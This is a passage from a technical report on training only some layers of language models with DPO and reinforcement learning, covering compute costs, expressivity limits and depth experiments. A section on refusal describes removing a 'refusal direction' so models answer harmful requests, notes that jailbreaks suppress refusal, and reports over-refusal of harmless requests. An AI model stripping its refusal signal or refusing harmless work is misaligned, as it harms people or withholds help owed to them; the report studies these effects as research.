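The model state is 44 GB in all three cases. The reference model needs its own copy of only the 8 trained blocks, because the frozen blocks above them have the same weights in both models. But those upper blocks must run twice, since they receive different vectors from the policy and the reference. Caching also saves less for a middle window, which drops from 5 units to 4.25.

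If the middle layers turn out to learn preferences better, a developer who trains them instead of the late layers will need 43% more compute, 5 units rather than 3.5. That is still well below the 8 units of a full run.

### Measured memory and step times

Chen and colleagues profiled their LoRA runs on an NVIDIA H800 GPU, and their measurements check part of this arithmetic. "Middle" is their run on the middle third of the blocks, "Matched" is its matched control, and "All" uses the full rank of 16 in every block.

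| Model and run | Trainable parameters | Peak memory | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Middle | 3.2 million | 59.7 GiB | 1.32 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Matched | 3.2 million | 77.3 GiB | 1.62 s |
| Qwen2.5-7B, All | 10.1 million | 77.4 GiB | 1.59 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Middle | 4.7 million | 58.4 GiB | 1.45 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Matched | 4.7 million | 76.4 GiB | 1.80 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, All | 13.6 million | 76.6 GiB | 1.77 s |

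Middle used 17.6 to 18.1 GiB less memory than Matched, and its training steps took 18.6 to 19.2% less time. All trained about three times as many parameters as Matched but used almost the same memory and time. On Qwen, All's gradients and optimizer state were only about 80 MiB larger than Matched's. With LoRA, memory use and step time therefore depended heavily on where the trained parameters were and hardly at all on how many there were.

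Middle should take about 12% less time per step than Matched, based on the count of units. These runs had no shared lower pass, so Matched takes 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 units, and Middle takes about 5.3 because it skips the backward pass through the lowest third of the blocks. The rest of the measured reduction probably comes from lower LoRA overhead, since Middle has corrections in only a third of the blocks.

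Chen and colleagues caution that the savings are specific to their implementation and hardware, and that every run still makes a full forward pass through the frozen model. The memory saving also depends on checkpointing, which they mention for their 14-billion-parameter model but not for these two. A run that used it would probably save much less. They did not profile a late window, but by the same arithmetic, one covering the last 9 of Qwen's 28 blocks would take about 23% less compute than Matched, and the saving would be larger with a shared lower pass.

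On Qwen, one epoch on the 10,000 pairs (625 steps) takes about 17 minutes for Matched and 14 for Middle. At that scale, a developer is more likely to care about fitting the run on a smaller GPU than about finishing three minutes sooner.

A second set of measurements seems to contradict the arithmetic. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) copied the bottom block of Qwen2.5-7B, inserted the copy below the original blocks and initialized it to pass its input through unchanged. They then trained only that copy with DPO. Training took 50 minutes, compared with 1 hour 50 minutes for LoRA and 3 hours 35 minutes for full fine-tuning. LoRA took the same time at rank 8 as at rank 128, which again suggests that the number of trainable parameters has little effect on speed.

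Training a single block should be slowest at the bottom of the model, because the gradient has to pass through all 28 original blocks to reach it. Including the reference model, the run should take about 6 units of compute, or around 2 hours 40 minutes, compared with 8 units for full fine-tuning. The estimate for LoRA is the same, and that run was also faster than predicted.

The full run may have been unusually slow, which would explain part of the difference. Its model state is well over 100 GB, so it has to be split across several GPUs, which then spend time exchanging weights and gradients. The added block also avoids LoRA's overhead in the 28 original blocks. If removing that overhead sped up the whole step as much as it does a single matrix, LoRA's 1 hour 50 minutes would fall to a little under 70 minutes. The remaining difference could come from memory, since frozen blocks store fewer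 activations and leave room for larger batches on each GPU. Zhu, Xie and colleagues report a total batch size of 128 but not how they divided it, so it's hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

This result therefore isn't good evidence that bottom layers take little compute to train. With the same software and batch settings, training a single block at the top should have been even faster, because the gradient would have had to pass back through almost no layers.

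### Reinforcement learning

In online reinforcement learning, the model has to generate new answers before it can learn from them. Every generated token passes through every block, which takes the same amount of compute whether the blocks are frozen or trainable. Generation is also slow for the amount of arithmetic involved, because the model produces one token at a time and the GPU reads all the weights for each one. Freezing the lower layers saves compute only during the update and, if the reference model shares those layers, during the reference model's forward pass.

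Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) timed the training of Llama 7B by PPO with LoRA in *Efficient RLHF*. Each sample took 18.75 seconds, of which inference, including generating answers, took 17.23 and the update took 1.52. Eliminating the update time entirely would have shortened the run by only about 8%.

Their own method, Hydra-PPO, saved much more time by saving memory. Despite its similar name, it works differently from DeepMind's design. The policy, value function, reference model and reward model all share one complete base model, with two sets of LoRA corrections that the software switches on and off. This cut the memory for model weights from 53.2 to 15.9 GB, so each GPU could process four samples at once instead of one. The time per sample fell to 6.47 seconds, although the update took slightly longer, at 1.59 seconds. Freezing the lower layers could speed up generation in the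 same way if the memory it frees allows larger batches.

Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) found a similar limit when they compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Training reward models, which involves no generation, was 1.15 to 1.9 times as fast with LoRA and used 43 to 74% as much peak memory. Reinforcement learning, including the time spent sampling and scoring answers, was only 1.05 to 1.3 times as fast with LoRA and used 74 to 80% as much peak memory.

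## What a late-layer update can and cannot learn

A late-layer run can save more than half the compute of full DPO, but the trained blocks can use only what the frozen blocks output. If h is the frozen part and g is the trained part, the model computes g(h(x)) for a prompt x. In the running example, h is the embeddings and blocks 1 to 24, and g is blocks 25 to 32 plus the final normalization and the head. Training changes only g, so block 25 still receives the same vectors for each prompt, one per token position.

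### Missing information and missing steps

If two prompts gave the same vectors at every position, training could never make g produce different outputs for them. Such exact matches are very rare in a transformer. Blocks only add to the residual stream, so some trace of the original tokens usually remains at block 25, and the attention in g can use every position.

More often the information is there, but using it takes several more steps. Suppose a chemicals supplier wants its model to decline orders that break an export rule. The rule depends on what the chemical is for, where the buyer is, and how the two combine. If the lower blocks already work out whether an order breaks the rule, g only has to connect that result to a refusal; otherwise, g has to work it out too, using only its eight blocks.

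The order of the blocks adds to the problem, because within a forward pass each block's output reaches only later blocks. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and found that commonsense and retrieval tasks depended mostly on the early ones. If the model doesn't identify which chemical the buyer means until block 27, it can't then use block 5 to retrieve what it knows about that chemical. Full fine-tuning could train an earlier block to identify the chemical.

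The training loss may not show any of this. Eight blocks of an 8-billion-parameter model have more than enough weights to memorize a typical preference dataset. They can also learn to rely on a keyword that appears in most of the forbidden orders. The loss then falls, but the model still fails on new orders that don't contain the keyword.

### A toy case with two features

Suppose the frozen blocks supply two numbers, each 0 or 1. The number a is 1 if the user wrote in French rather than English, and b is 1 if the user wants a text translated into the other language. The model should answer in French when exactly one of a and b is 1.

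| User's message | a | b | Answer in French? | a + b − 0.5 | ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, ordinary question | 0 | 0 | No | −0.5 | 0 |
| French, ordinary question | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| English, translation | 0 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 1 |
| French, translation | 1 | 1 | No | 1.5 | 0 |

A linear read-out computes w₁a + w₂b + c and chooses French if the result is positive. To get all four cases right, it would need c ≤ 0, w₁ + c > 0, w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0. Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Since c ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + c must also be positive, which contradicts the last condition. A linear read-out can therefore get at most three of the four cases right, as in the fifth column, where only the French translation request gets the wrong language.

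One feed-forward layer with two hidden units solves the problem. ReLU, a common nonlinear step, turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last column is positive exactly when the answer should be in French.

Now suppose the frozen blocks supply only a. For either value of a, one message needs a French answer and the other an English one, so no number of trained blocks working from a alone can get more than two of the four right. But if the frozen blocks already supplied a third number that was 1 when exactly one of a and b was 1, a linear read-out would be enough.

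An output head is linear apart from the normalization before it, so training even one whole block lets the model learn much more than training the head alone. This fits Lee, Tang and Lin's BERT results, in which training only the output layer did far worse than also training the last three blocks.

### A theorem about tuning the final layers

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove a limit on late-layer tuning for a network simpler than a language model. The network is fully connected, with L layers of width D ≥ 2, each a weight matrix followed by a ReLU. The weights are drawn independently at random from continuous distributions, and the target is a one-layer network of the same width. With probability 1, no setting of the last L − 1 layers makes the random network compute the same function as the target.

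A rough explanation is that the frozen first layer loses information. Each of its ReLUs outputs 0 for every negative input, which erases the differences among those inputs. The target has its own cut-offs, and the frozen layer's random weights will almost surely put its cut-offs in different places.

LoRA corrections in every layer, together with new bias terms, can match the target once their rank reaches the model's width divided by its number of layers. For a model with 10 layers of width 1,000, that is rank 100, or 2 million parameters in the corrections. Training all 9 million weights in the last nine layers of the same model still isn't enough to match the target.

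The theorem shows that a smaller update spread across all the layers can sometimes do what a larger update at the top can't, but it's weak evidence about language models. It concerns an exact match and doesn't show whether training would find the LoRA solution. The frozen layer is random, while a pretrained model's lower blocks have learned useful features. The network also has no skip connections, the additions that carry information past each transformer block. Zeng and Lee prove a theorem for transformers too, but it also leaves out skip connections and includes no comparison with tuning the final layers.

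### Generated tokens go back to the first block

The argument so far covers a single forward pass, but generating an answer takes hundreds, and the model feeds each new token back into the first block. The frozen blocks then process text that the trained blocks helped produce, so a late-layer update can indirectly change what the frozen blocks compute.

Suppose training teaches the model to begin every answer to a chemical order with "First, I'll check what this is for and where it's going." This requires very little information from h, because the model can write the same sentence every time. Once the sentence is in the text, all 32 blocks process it, and the lower ones may retrieve facts that they would not have retrieved from the order alone. If the model then writes down the chemical's use and the buyer's country, later passes can use both. In the toy case, the model could first write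 that the user wrote in French, then that they want a translation, and the next pass could combine the two.

The limit therefore restricts a single forward pass more than a whole answer. But the model may need to write a lot to work around the limit, because a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits, while the vector at each position has 4,096 numbers. The frozen blocks must also already encode the relevant facts.

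What the model learns also depends on the training data. If the preferred answers in a DPO dataset are one-line refusals, the loss doesn't train the model to write a check before answering. Reinforcement learning could still lead the model to write one, because it samples the model's own answers and rewards the ones that turn out well.

Song and colleagues' tests of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, provide some evidence for this feedback. When they compared the probabilities of the answer options, removing layers near the bottom of the model did the most damage. When the model had to write out its answer, removing middle and late layers also lowered performance substantially. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency. Feedback probably contributes, since one bad token affects everything written after it.

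Late layers can also matter a great deal for reasoning. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on grade-school maths problems fell sharply when certain single layers were removed, including the last one, and the worst drops were more than 50 percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the early and middle layers mattered most. Removing a layer shows how much a finished model relies on it, but not what that layer could learn from preference data.

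### The view that alignment is mostly style

If preference training mostly changes how a model phrases things, these limits may rarely matter. *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment* (Shi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) traces this view to two papers from 2023. In LIMA, Zhou and colleagues got a good chat model by fine-tuning on just 1,000 carefully selected examples, and argued that nearly all of its knowledge came from pretraining. Lin and colleagues compared models' token probabilities before and after alignment and found that most of the changes were in "stylistic tokens" such as transition words, while tokens that carried knowledge changed little.

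This is a decent reason to expect late-layer training to work for a lot of ordinary preference data. But counting changed tokens can understate how much the model's behavior has changed. "Sure" and "I can't" are both short, common openings, yet the choice between them can determine whether the model helps someone build a weapon. The LIMA result also comes from supervised fine-tuning of the whole network, so it doesn't show that the last few blocks could have learned the same thing.

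Methods that freeze the language model and act only at its output are a more direct test. *PALC* (Lee and In, 2026) trains a small module that reads the model's hidden states and adds a correction to each vocabulary token's score. Lee and In report that it beats most other methods that align a model during generation, and that human preferences take up surprisingly few dimensions.

According to Papernotes' *PALC*, an automated summary of the paper, the module adds 9.2 million parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model. With GPT-5 as the judge, its answers beat the base model's 55% of the time and lost 38%. Against DPO, they won 39% and lost 57%. Correcting the output therefore gave part of the benefit of preference training. DPO may have done better because it also updates earlier layers, but the two methods also differ in training loss and in the number of parameters they train.

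Preferences take up few dimensions, but that also doesn't show that a late-layer update can learn them. Whether an order breaks the export rule is a yes-or-no question, but answering it can take many steps.

### What COALA trains

In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, Feng and Pilanci (2026) also freeze the language model. Their method, COALA, trains a two-layer network on the final hidden state for each piece of text to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. It then freezes that network's first layer and refits the second. The refitting is a convex problem, so the optimizer can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

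The result is a score for comparing answers. At every fifth token during generation, the software takes a pool of likely next tokens from the frozen model, appends each one to the text and scores the resulting hidden state. The scores then shift the model's probabilities.

COALA differs from training the last few blocks because it makes an extra pass through the whole network for each candidate token before the small network scores it. In the main experiments, the language model had also undergone supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset before COALA froze it.

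The results for Llama-3.1-8B are still informative about what frozen features contain. The accuracy column shows the small network's accuracy after its first stage of training, and the length-adjusted win rates are against GPT-4's answers.

| Dataset | Accuracy on preferred vs rejected | Supervised model's win rate | COALA's win rate | DPO's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film-review sentiment) | 90.4% | 8.2% | 27.6% | 21.8% |
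| EduFeedback (tutoring) | 71.0% | 10.9% | 40.9% | 40.7% |
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | 57.7% | 7.4% | 20.6% | 18.9% |

The accuracies fit the argument quite well. The small network could easily detect whether a review was positive, but on general preferences it was not much better than chance. Frozen features may not be the only reason for the weaker result. The differences between answers in UltraFeedback can be subtle, and Feng and Pilanci don't report how a fully trained reward model does on the same pairs.

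The win rates are harder to explain, because on UltraFeedback a network that is right 58% of the time nearly triples the supervised model's win rate and does slightly better than DPO. Some of that gain may come from how COALA samples tokens rather than what it learned about preferences.

Feng and Pilanci say that freezing the model can keep it from learning "deep semantic shifts". They expect their method to do worse than full fine-tuning when the frozen features don't separate the preferred answer from the rejected one, as with fine points of creative writing, or when a task needs structural changes in how the model writes.

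### How a model decides to refuse

Refusing a request involves a simple stock phrase and a decision about when to use it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found that Gemma 2B's refusals usually start with "I", and that the probability of that token was enough to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. A late block can easily raise or lower this probability, but determining when to do so is harder.

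Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the residual stream over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, at the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one to get a direction for each layer, and kept the direction that best controlled refusal. Removing it throughout the model made the model answer harmful requests, while adding it at a single layer made the model refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

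Arditi and colleagues searched for a refusal direction only in the first four-fifths of the layers, because they wanted to avoid directions that simply block words like "I". People sometimes cite the result as evidence that refusal forms in the middle layers, but the search could not have found a direction in the last fifth. The result does show that a signal strong enough to cause refusal can exist before that point. In a 32-block model, the cut-off means the direction is found no later than the input to block 25, the boundary in the running example.

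For harms that a chat model already refuses, h probably contains a usable signal. A late update can make the model refuse more or less often when that signal is present, or refuse in different words. It can't change which prompts produce the signal in h, so to refuse other prompts, g would have to use other information in the frozen vectors.

*Minionese* (2026) describes two replies from 2025 that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness, at the instruction, and for refusal, at the tokens after it. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

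That finding is encouraging for late-layer training. If the harmfulness signal is still present where the trained blocks begin, those blocks only need to learn to act on it, which is much easier than learning to recognize harm.

A late-layer update could also make the model refuse too much. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals. The directions for safety-related refusals were similar to each other and less similar to those for requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. Yet steering along each direction produced much the same trade-off between proper and needless refusals, and the analysis found a shared core with parts specific to each category. If a late-layer update mostly strengthens the shared core, training the model to refuse one new kind of request could also make it refuse harmless ones.

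### Predictions for five behaviours

The table applies the argument to a run that trains the last 8 of 32 blocks in a capable chat model. Its entries are predictions, not measured results.

| Behaviour | What the frozen blocks must supply | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | The topic and mood of the conversation | The model learns it well. |
| Format | The type of request and the position in the answer | The model learns it well, except perhaps for rules that need exact counting, such as a word limit. |
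| Refusal wording | A signal that the request is one to refuse | The model learns it well for requests it already refuses. |
| Recognizing a new kind of harm | Features that separate the harm from similar harmless requests | Without those features, the model learns the phrasings in the training data and misses many others. Writing out a check first would help if the model knows the relevant facts. |
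| A new multi-step judgement | Most of the intermediate results, in a form that eight blocks can combine | The model does poorly when it has to answer at once, and better when the preferred answers write out the steps. |

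## Preference training at different depths

Much of what preference data rewards is tone and format, so the argument so far suggests that late blocks should learn a fair share of it. Two groups of researchers have tested this by running DPO on different parts of the same model. Both found that late layers learned less than the whole network, and usually less than the same number of earlier layers. The late-layer runs were at a disadvantage, though, because one group trained at most three late blocks, the other trained only small corrections to their attention parts, and neither tuned the learning rate for each depth.

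### Top blocks against bottom blocks

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, started from Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 blocks, and Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32. They fine-tuned both on chat data and then ran DPO on UltraFeedback four times per model, training only the top block, the top three, the bottom block or the bottom three. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared the answers with a fixed baseline model's on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The scores are win rates in percent, and the AlpacaEval column corrects for the tendency of judge models to favour long answers. These are the results for the 8B model:

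| Blocks trained | AlpacaEval 2 | Share of full gain | Arena-Hard | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 3.06 | – | 3.6 | – |
| Top 1 | 4.03 | 6% | 8.2 | 20% |
| Top 3 | 4.05 | 6% | 10.4 | 30% |
| Bottom 1 | 14.94 | 69% | 24.8 | 94% |
| Bottom 3 | 16.38 | 78% | 25.3 | 96% |
| All 32 | 20.16 | 100% | 26.2 | 100% |

The share is a run's improvement over the starting model divided by full DPO's improvement. For the top block on AlpacaEval, that is (4.03 − 3.06) / (20.16 − 3.06), or 6%.

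Training the bottom three blocks worked much better than training the top three on both benchmarks, but the share of the full gain recovered varied a lot between benchmarks. Training the top three recovered 6% on one and 30% on the other. Without the length correction, training the bottom three scored slightly higher than full DPO on AlpacaEval (15.51 against 15.02). The pattern was the same for the 3B model. Training its top three blocks scored below the starting model on AlpacaEval (1.85 against 2.83) but recovered 28% of the gain on Arena-Hard, while training the bottom three recovered 74% and 101%.

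Training the top of the 8B model lowered its score on a third benchmark, MT-Bench, which rates answers from 1 to 10. Before DPO, the model scored 6.99 on the first turn of a conversation and 6.43 on the second. It scored 5.67 after DPO on the top block and 6.32 after DPO on the top three, so training these blocks did change its answers.

### Were the settings fair to the top blocks?

All the depth runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and a β of 0.01. The full DPO run on the 8B model used a learning rate ten times lower, which Zhu and colleagues had picked by trying several. When they trained all of Qwen2.5-7B at both rates in their follow-up paper on flexible realignment, it scored 25.20 on AlpacaEval at the lower rate and 12.05 at the higher one. The table above therefore compares untuned partial runs with a tuned full run, and every partial run might have done better with its own learning-rate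 search.

Their results with an extra block at the bottom of the model suggest roughly how much tuning the settings could help. On Llama-3.1-8B, that block scored 17.66 with the settings of the depth runs and 20.45 with tuned settings. A gain of 3 points would not close the 12-point gap between the top three blocks and the bottom three. But poor settings can lower scores by much more than 3 points. With β at 0.1, the same extra block scored 7.08 on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard, where the top three blocks scored about the same.

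The bigger problem is that only three blocks were trained, or 9% of the 8B model, while the running example in this report trains 25%. No run trained the top 8 or top 16 blocks. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) suggests that the number of blocks matters, although its training target was calibration (making a model's confidence match how often it is right) rather than preferences. Training the last 8 blocks instead of the last 4 cut the calibration error from 0.116 to 0.056 in Gemma 2 2B and from 0.222 to 0.110 in Phi-3.5-Mini. The trlX runs described earlier also trained 8 late blocks, and people clearly preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's.

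I would read Zhu and colleagues' table as good evidence against training one to three late blocks, and weak evidence about training eight.

### An extra block at the bottom

The bottom-block results led Zhu and colleagues to add a block instead of retraining an old one. This is the copied bottom block from the timing comparison above. Setting the last matrix in each of its two parts to zero makes it pass its input through unchanged at the start. With tuned settings, training only this block roughly matched full DPO on four models:

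| Model | AlpacaEval 2, full DPO | Added block | Arena-Hard, full DPO | Added block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.44 | 11.53 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.16 | 20.45 | 26.2 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.38 | 9.13 | 15.6 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.20 | 25.74 | 45.5 | 45.1 |

This comparison slightly overstates how closely the added block matches full training. Another full run on Qwen2.5-7B, with a β of 0.005, scored 26.94 and 46.7, a little above the added block on both benchmarks. The added block also did worse in the second turn of conversations on most of the models.

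On Qwen2.5-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that adding a block initialized as a copy gave an AlpacaEval score of 25.74, compared with 20.00 for a randomly initialized block. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding two or three blocks gave lower AlpacaEval scores than adding one, at least with the same settings.

The design also lets a user adjust the strength of the alignment. The software runs the text through the model with and without the added block, then mixes the two sets of token scores, and it can exaggerate the difference between them. Doubling the difference raised the 8B model's Arena-Hard score to 34.3. The same method gave 36.3 with the fully trained model, so this isn't an advantage of training at the bottom.

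One block at the bottom can do so much because every original block processes its output, so a small change there can redirect the whole computation. But it can't use anything the higher blocks compute. It may act a bit like a well-chosen system prompt, shifting how the rest of the model treats any text. That would suit general chat preferences, where nearly every prompt calls for the same sort of change. Whether it would also suit a narrow rule, like the chemical supplier's, is untested.

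### Sliding a window through the model

Zhu and colleagues compared only the early and late layers. The 2026 revision of *Hierarchical Alignment* covers the middle layers as well. The researchers ran DPO with a β of 0.1 on 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless dialogue. Each run trained a window of consecutive blocks (nine of the 28 in Qwen2.5-7B or eleven of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B) through rank-16 LoRA corrections to the attention matrices.

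The table gives the average loss on held-out pairs over three random seeds. Blocks are numbered from 1. The share is the drop in loss from the starting value of 0.693, divided by the drop in the all-layer run.

| Qwen blocks | Loss | Share | Llama blocks | Loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.6919 | 7% | 1–11 | 0.6699 | 60% |
| 4–12 | 0.6894 | 20% | 4–14 | 0.6584 | 90% |
| 7–15 | 0.6846 | 45% | 7–17 | 0.6559 | 97% |
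| 10–18 | 0.6799 | 70% | 10–20 | 0.6582 | 91% |
| 11–19 | 0.6769 | 85% | 12–22 | 0.6627 | 79% |
| 14–22 | 0.6753 | 94% | 15–25 | 0.6725 | 53% |
| 17–25 | 0.6811 | 64% | 18–28 | 0.6822 | 28% |
| 20–28 | 0.6854 | 41% | 22–32 | 0.6817 | 30% |
| Matched control | 0.6856 | 40% | Matched control | 0.6684 | 64% |
| All 28 | 0.6742 | 100% | All 32 | 0.6546 | 100% |

The best window is a little above the middle in Qwen and a little below it in Llama. In both models, putting the parameters in the middle third gave a lower loss than the matched control, which spreads the same number over every block. The difference was 0.0086 for Qwen and 0.0057 for Llama, and both 95% intervals exclude zero.

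The late third of the layers was the worst place to train on Llama, with less than half the matched control's share. On Qwen, it tied with the matched control and easily beat the early third.

All-layer training had the lowest average loss in both. It also trained three times as many parameters, and its lead over the researchers' selected windows is too small to be certain with three seeds. All-layer training clearly beat training the middle third on Qwen2.5-3B, but the difference was unresolved on Qwen2.5-14B.

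### Unable to learn, or barely trained?

All of these changes are small. On a typical held-out pair, training all layers of Qwen raised the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one to about 1.6 times the reference model's odds. Training only the late third of the layers raised them to about 1.2 times.

With only its late third trained, Qwen still favoured the preferred answer, relative to the reference, in 59.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 59.4% for the all-layer run. Training blocks 17 to 25 gave 60.6%. The late-third run stayed closer to the reference, with a KL divergence about an eighth of the all-layer run's.

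For small updates, KL grows roughly with the square of the margin between the answers, so the squared margin divided by the KL is a crude measure of how effectively an update widens the margin for its size. On Qwen, this ratio is about 0.25 for both the late-third and all-layer runs, so a higher learning rate might have closed much of the gap in margin between them. On Llama, it is 0.18 for the late-third run and 0.38 for the all-layer run, so the late-layer update there seems to have been less effective for its size as well as smaller.

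The runs in *Hierarchical Alignment* are also limited because they changed only the attention part of each block. The feed-forward part holds about four fifths of a block's weights in Llama-3.1-8B, so training whole late blocks could give a different ranking.

The bottom nine blocks of Qwen2.5-7B learned almost nothing in these runs, which conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' finding that a single block added at the bottom of the same model matched full DPO. The two experiments used different data, values of β and kinds of update, any of which could explain the conflict. β is a plausible cause, because the added block also did badly on Llama at the value used here, 0.1. A low score for a group of layers under one training setup therefore doesn't show that those layers can't learn preferences.

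### Removing part of an all-layer update

For *Hierarchical Alignment*, the researchers also took a finished all-layer run and switched off the LoRA corrections outside one third of the model. This shows where joint training had put the useful changes. The table compares it with training a similar window alone. (The groups differ by one block in two of the six cases.)

| Part of the model | Qwen, trained alone | Qwen, kept from all-layer run | Llama, trained alone | Llama, kept from all-layer run |
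|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early third | 7% | 16% | 60% | 50% |
| Middle third | 85% | 77% | 79% | 65% |
| Late third | 41% | 29% | 30% | 13% |

The middle third keeps most of the gain in both models. The late third keeps little, 0.291 of the gain in Qwen and 0.127 in Llama, but it achieves more when it is trained alone. This makes sense because the late blocks don't have to produce the gain when lower blocks can also change. The removal test, which used a single seed, therefore understates what a model can learn when only its late layers are trained.

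A larger increase in loss didn't necessarily mean worse answers. Removing the middle third's corrections from Llama raised the loss but left a judge model's overall score about the same. Removing the early third's corrections raised the loss less but lowered the score by 0.45, the largest drop in the experiment.

### Do the answers get better?

Any advantage the middle windows had in loss did not appear when judges compared answers. Three annotators per prompt compared the selected window with all-layer training on 120 prompts for each model. They preferred the all-layer answers by 9 percentage points on Qwen and 7 on Llama, though both intervals include zero. The annotators read machine translations into Chinese, which may have hidden some differences in style.

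Automatic tests mostly agree that training all layers works as well as or better than training only the selected window. On AlpacaEval 2 without length correction, Llama won 5.8% of comparisons before DPO, 7.2% with the selected window and 7.5% with all layers. Qwen won 52.2%, 52.5% and 54.2%, each with a standard error of 1.7 points. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions that a program can verify, the selected windows scored about a point lower than all-layer training, again within the noise. None of these comparisons includes a late window.

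In an exploratory run on another preference dataset, HelpSteer2, DPO made the answers slightly worse, and training only the late third of the layers scored best because it changed the model the least. On Qwen, the late third got an overall score of 3.047, against 2.880 for the middle third, 2.903 for all layers, and 3.067 for the model before preference training. The late third's training loss was 0.6929, practically the starting value. On Llama, the late third scored 1.680, exactly the same as the model before preference training.

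A model can also be seriously damaged even when its preference loss is low. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze Gemma 2 and trained a small adapter at a single layer with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The adapter works on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the residual stream into thousands of more interpretable features. In the 9B model, the adapter reached a lower preference loss than full SimPO training (2.46 against 2.74), but the model's accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 76% to zero.

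The same experiment complicates the idea that style belongs to the late layers. Switching off the adapter's changes to style features in the 2B model raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off those related to honesty, safety and ethics raised it only to 2.63. The adapter had mostly learned style. Yet a sweep over layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 had favoured layer 12, around the middle of the 2B model. (The sweep also rewarded adapters that changed few features, so it wasn't a pure test of depth.)

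### How a good fit can lower the reward

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) explains how DPO can fit its preference pairs and still make a model worse. A model with limited freedom can express only some reward functions. DPO looks for the one closest to the reward function behind the preferences, but which one counts as closest depends on which answers the dataset compares most often.

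Their example has three possible answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single trainable number, θ, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. θ starts at 0, so the answers are equally likely at first. Raising θ favours answer 1 at the expense of answer 2.

Suppose nearly all the pairs compare answers 1 and 3. People tend to prefer answer 1 to answer 3, so DPO raises θ. With β = 10, the best fit to those pairs is θ = 0.1, and the probabilities of answers 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.367, 0.301 and 0.332. The model now correctly favors answer 1 over answer 3, but answer 2, the best of the three, has become the least likely. The average reward has dropped from 2 to 1.97.

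Even a fully fine-tuned language model can't express every possible reward function, and freezing blocks can only reduce the range it can express. Training only the late layers may leave no way to make one kind of answer more likely without making less likely another kind that the dataset rarely covers.

### The first version said the opposite

Someone who reads only the 2025 version of *Hierarchical Alignment* will come away thinking that late layers are the best ones to train. For that version, the researchers used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, trained each third separately and had DeepSeek-R1 compare the answers. These are the net win rates (wins minus losses) over about 1,000 comparisons each:

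| Comparison | Grammar and fluency | Coherence and logic | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early third vs all layers | +0.52 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Middle third vs all layers | +0.53 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Late third vs all layers | +0.63 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| All layers vs no DPO | +0.62 | −0.12 | +0.03 |

The researchers concluded that late layers govern factuality and reasoning, and that training them avoids the damage that all-layer DPO did to logic.

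The grammar column is suspect because the run named first wins every time, by a similar and very large margin. All-layer training beats the untrained model but loses just as heavily to each of the thirds. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first would produce this pattern. The late third's lead on logic is about as large as the untrained model's, so it could again mean that the late third had changed little.

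For the revision, the researchers audited their pipeline and found a mismatch in where it split the prompt from the answer after converting text to tokens. They retrained the models for the main results, showed judges each pair in both orders, and dropped the claim about late layers. They also changed one of the model families, so the revision can't show how much of the original result came from the faulty split. Even so, the first version can no longer be used as evidence for the late-layer claim.

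### Better results for later layers

In DPO experiments from 2025 and 2026 that compare depths on equal terms, training the last layers never gives the best result. Late layers do better in some related kinds of training, such as calibration. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* compared groups of four layers in Llama-3.2-3B. The late and middle groups both had an error of 0.039, slightly lower than the early group's 0.046.

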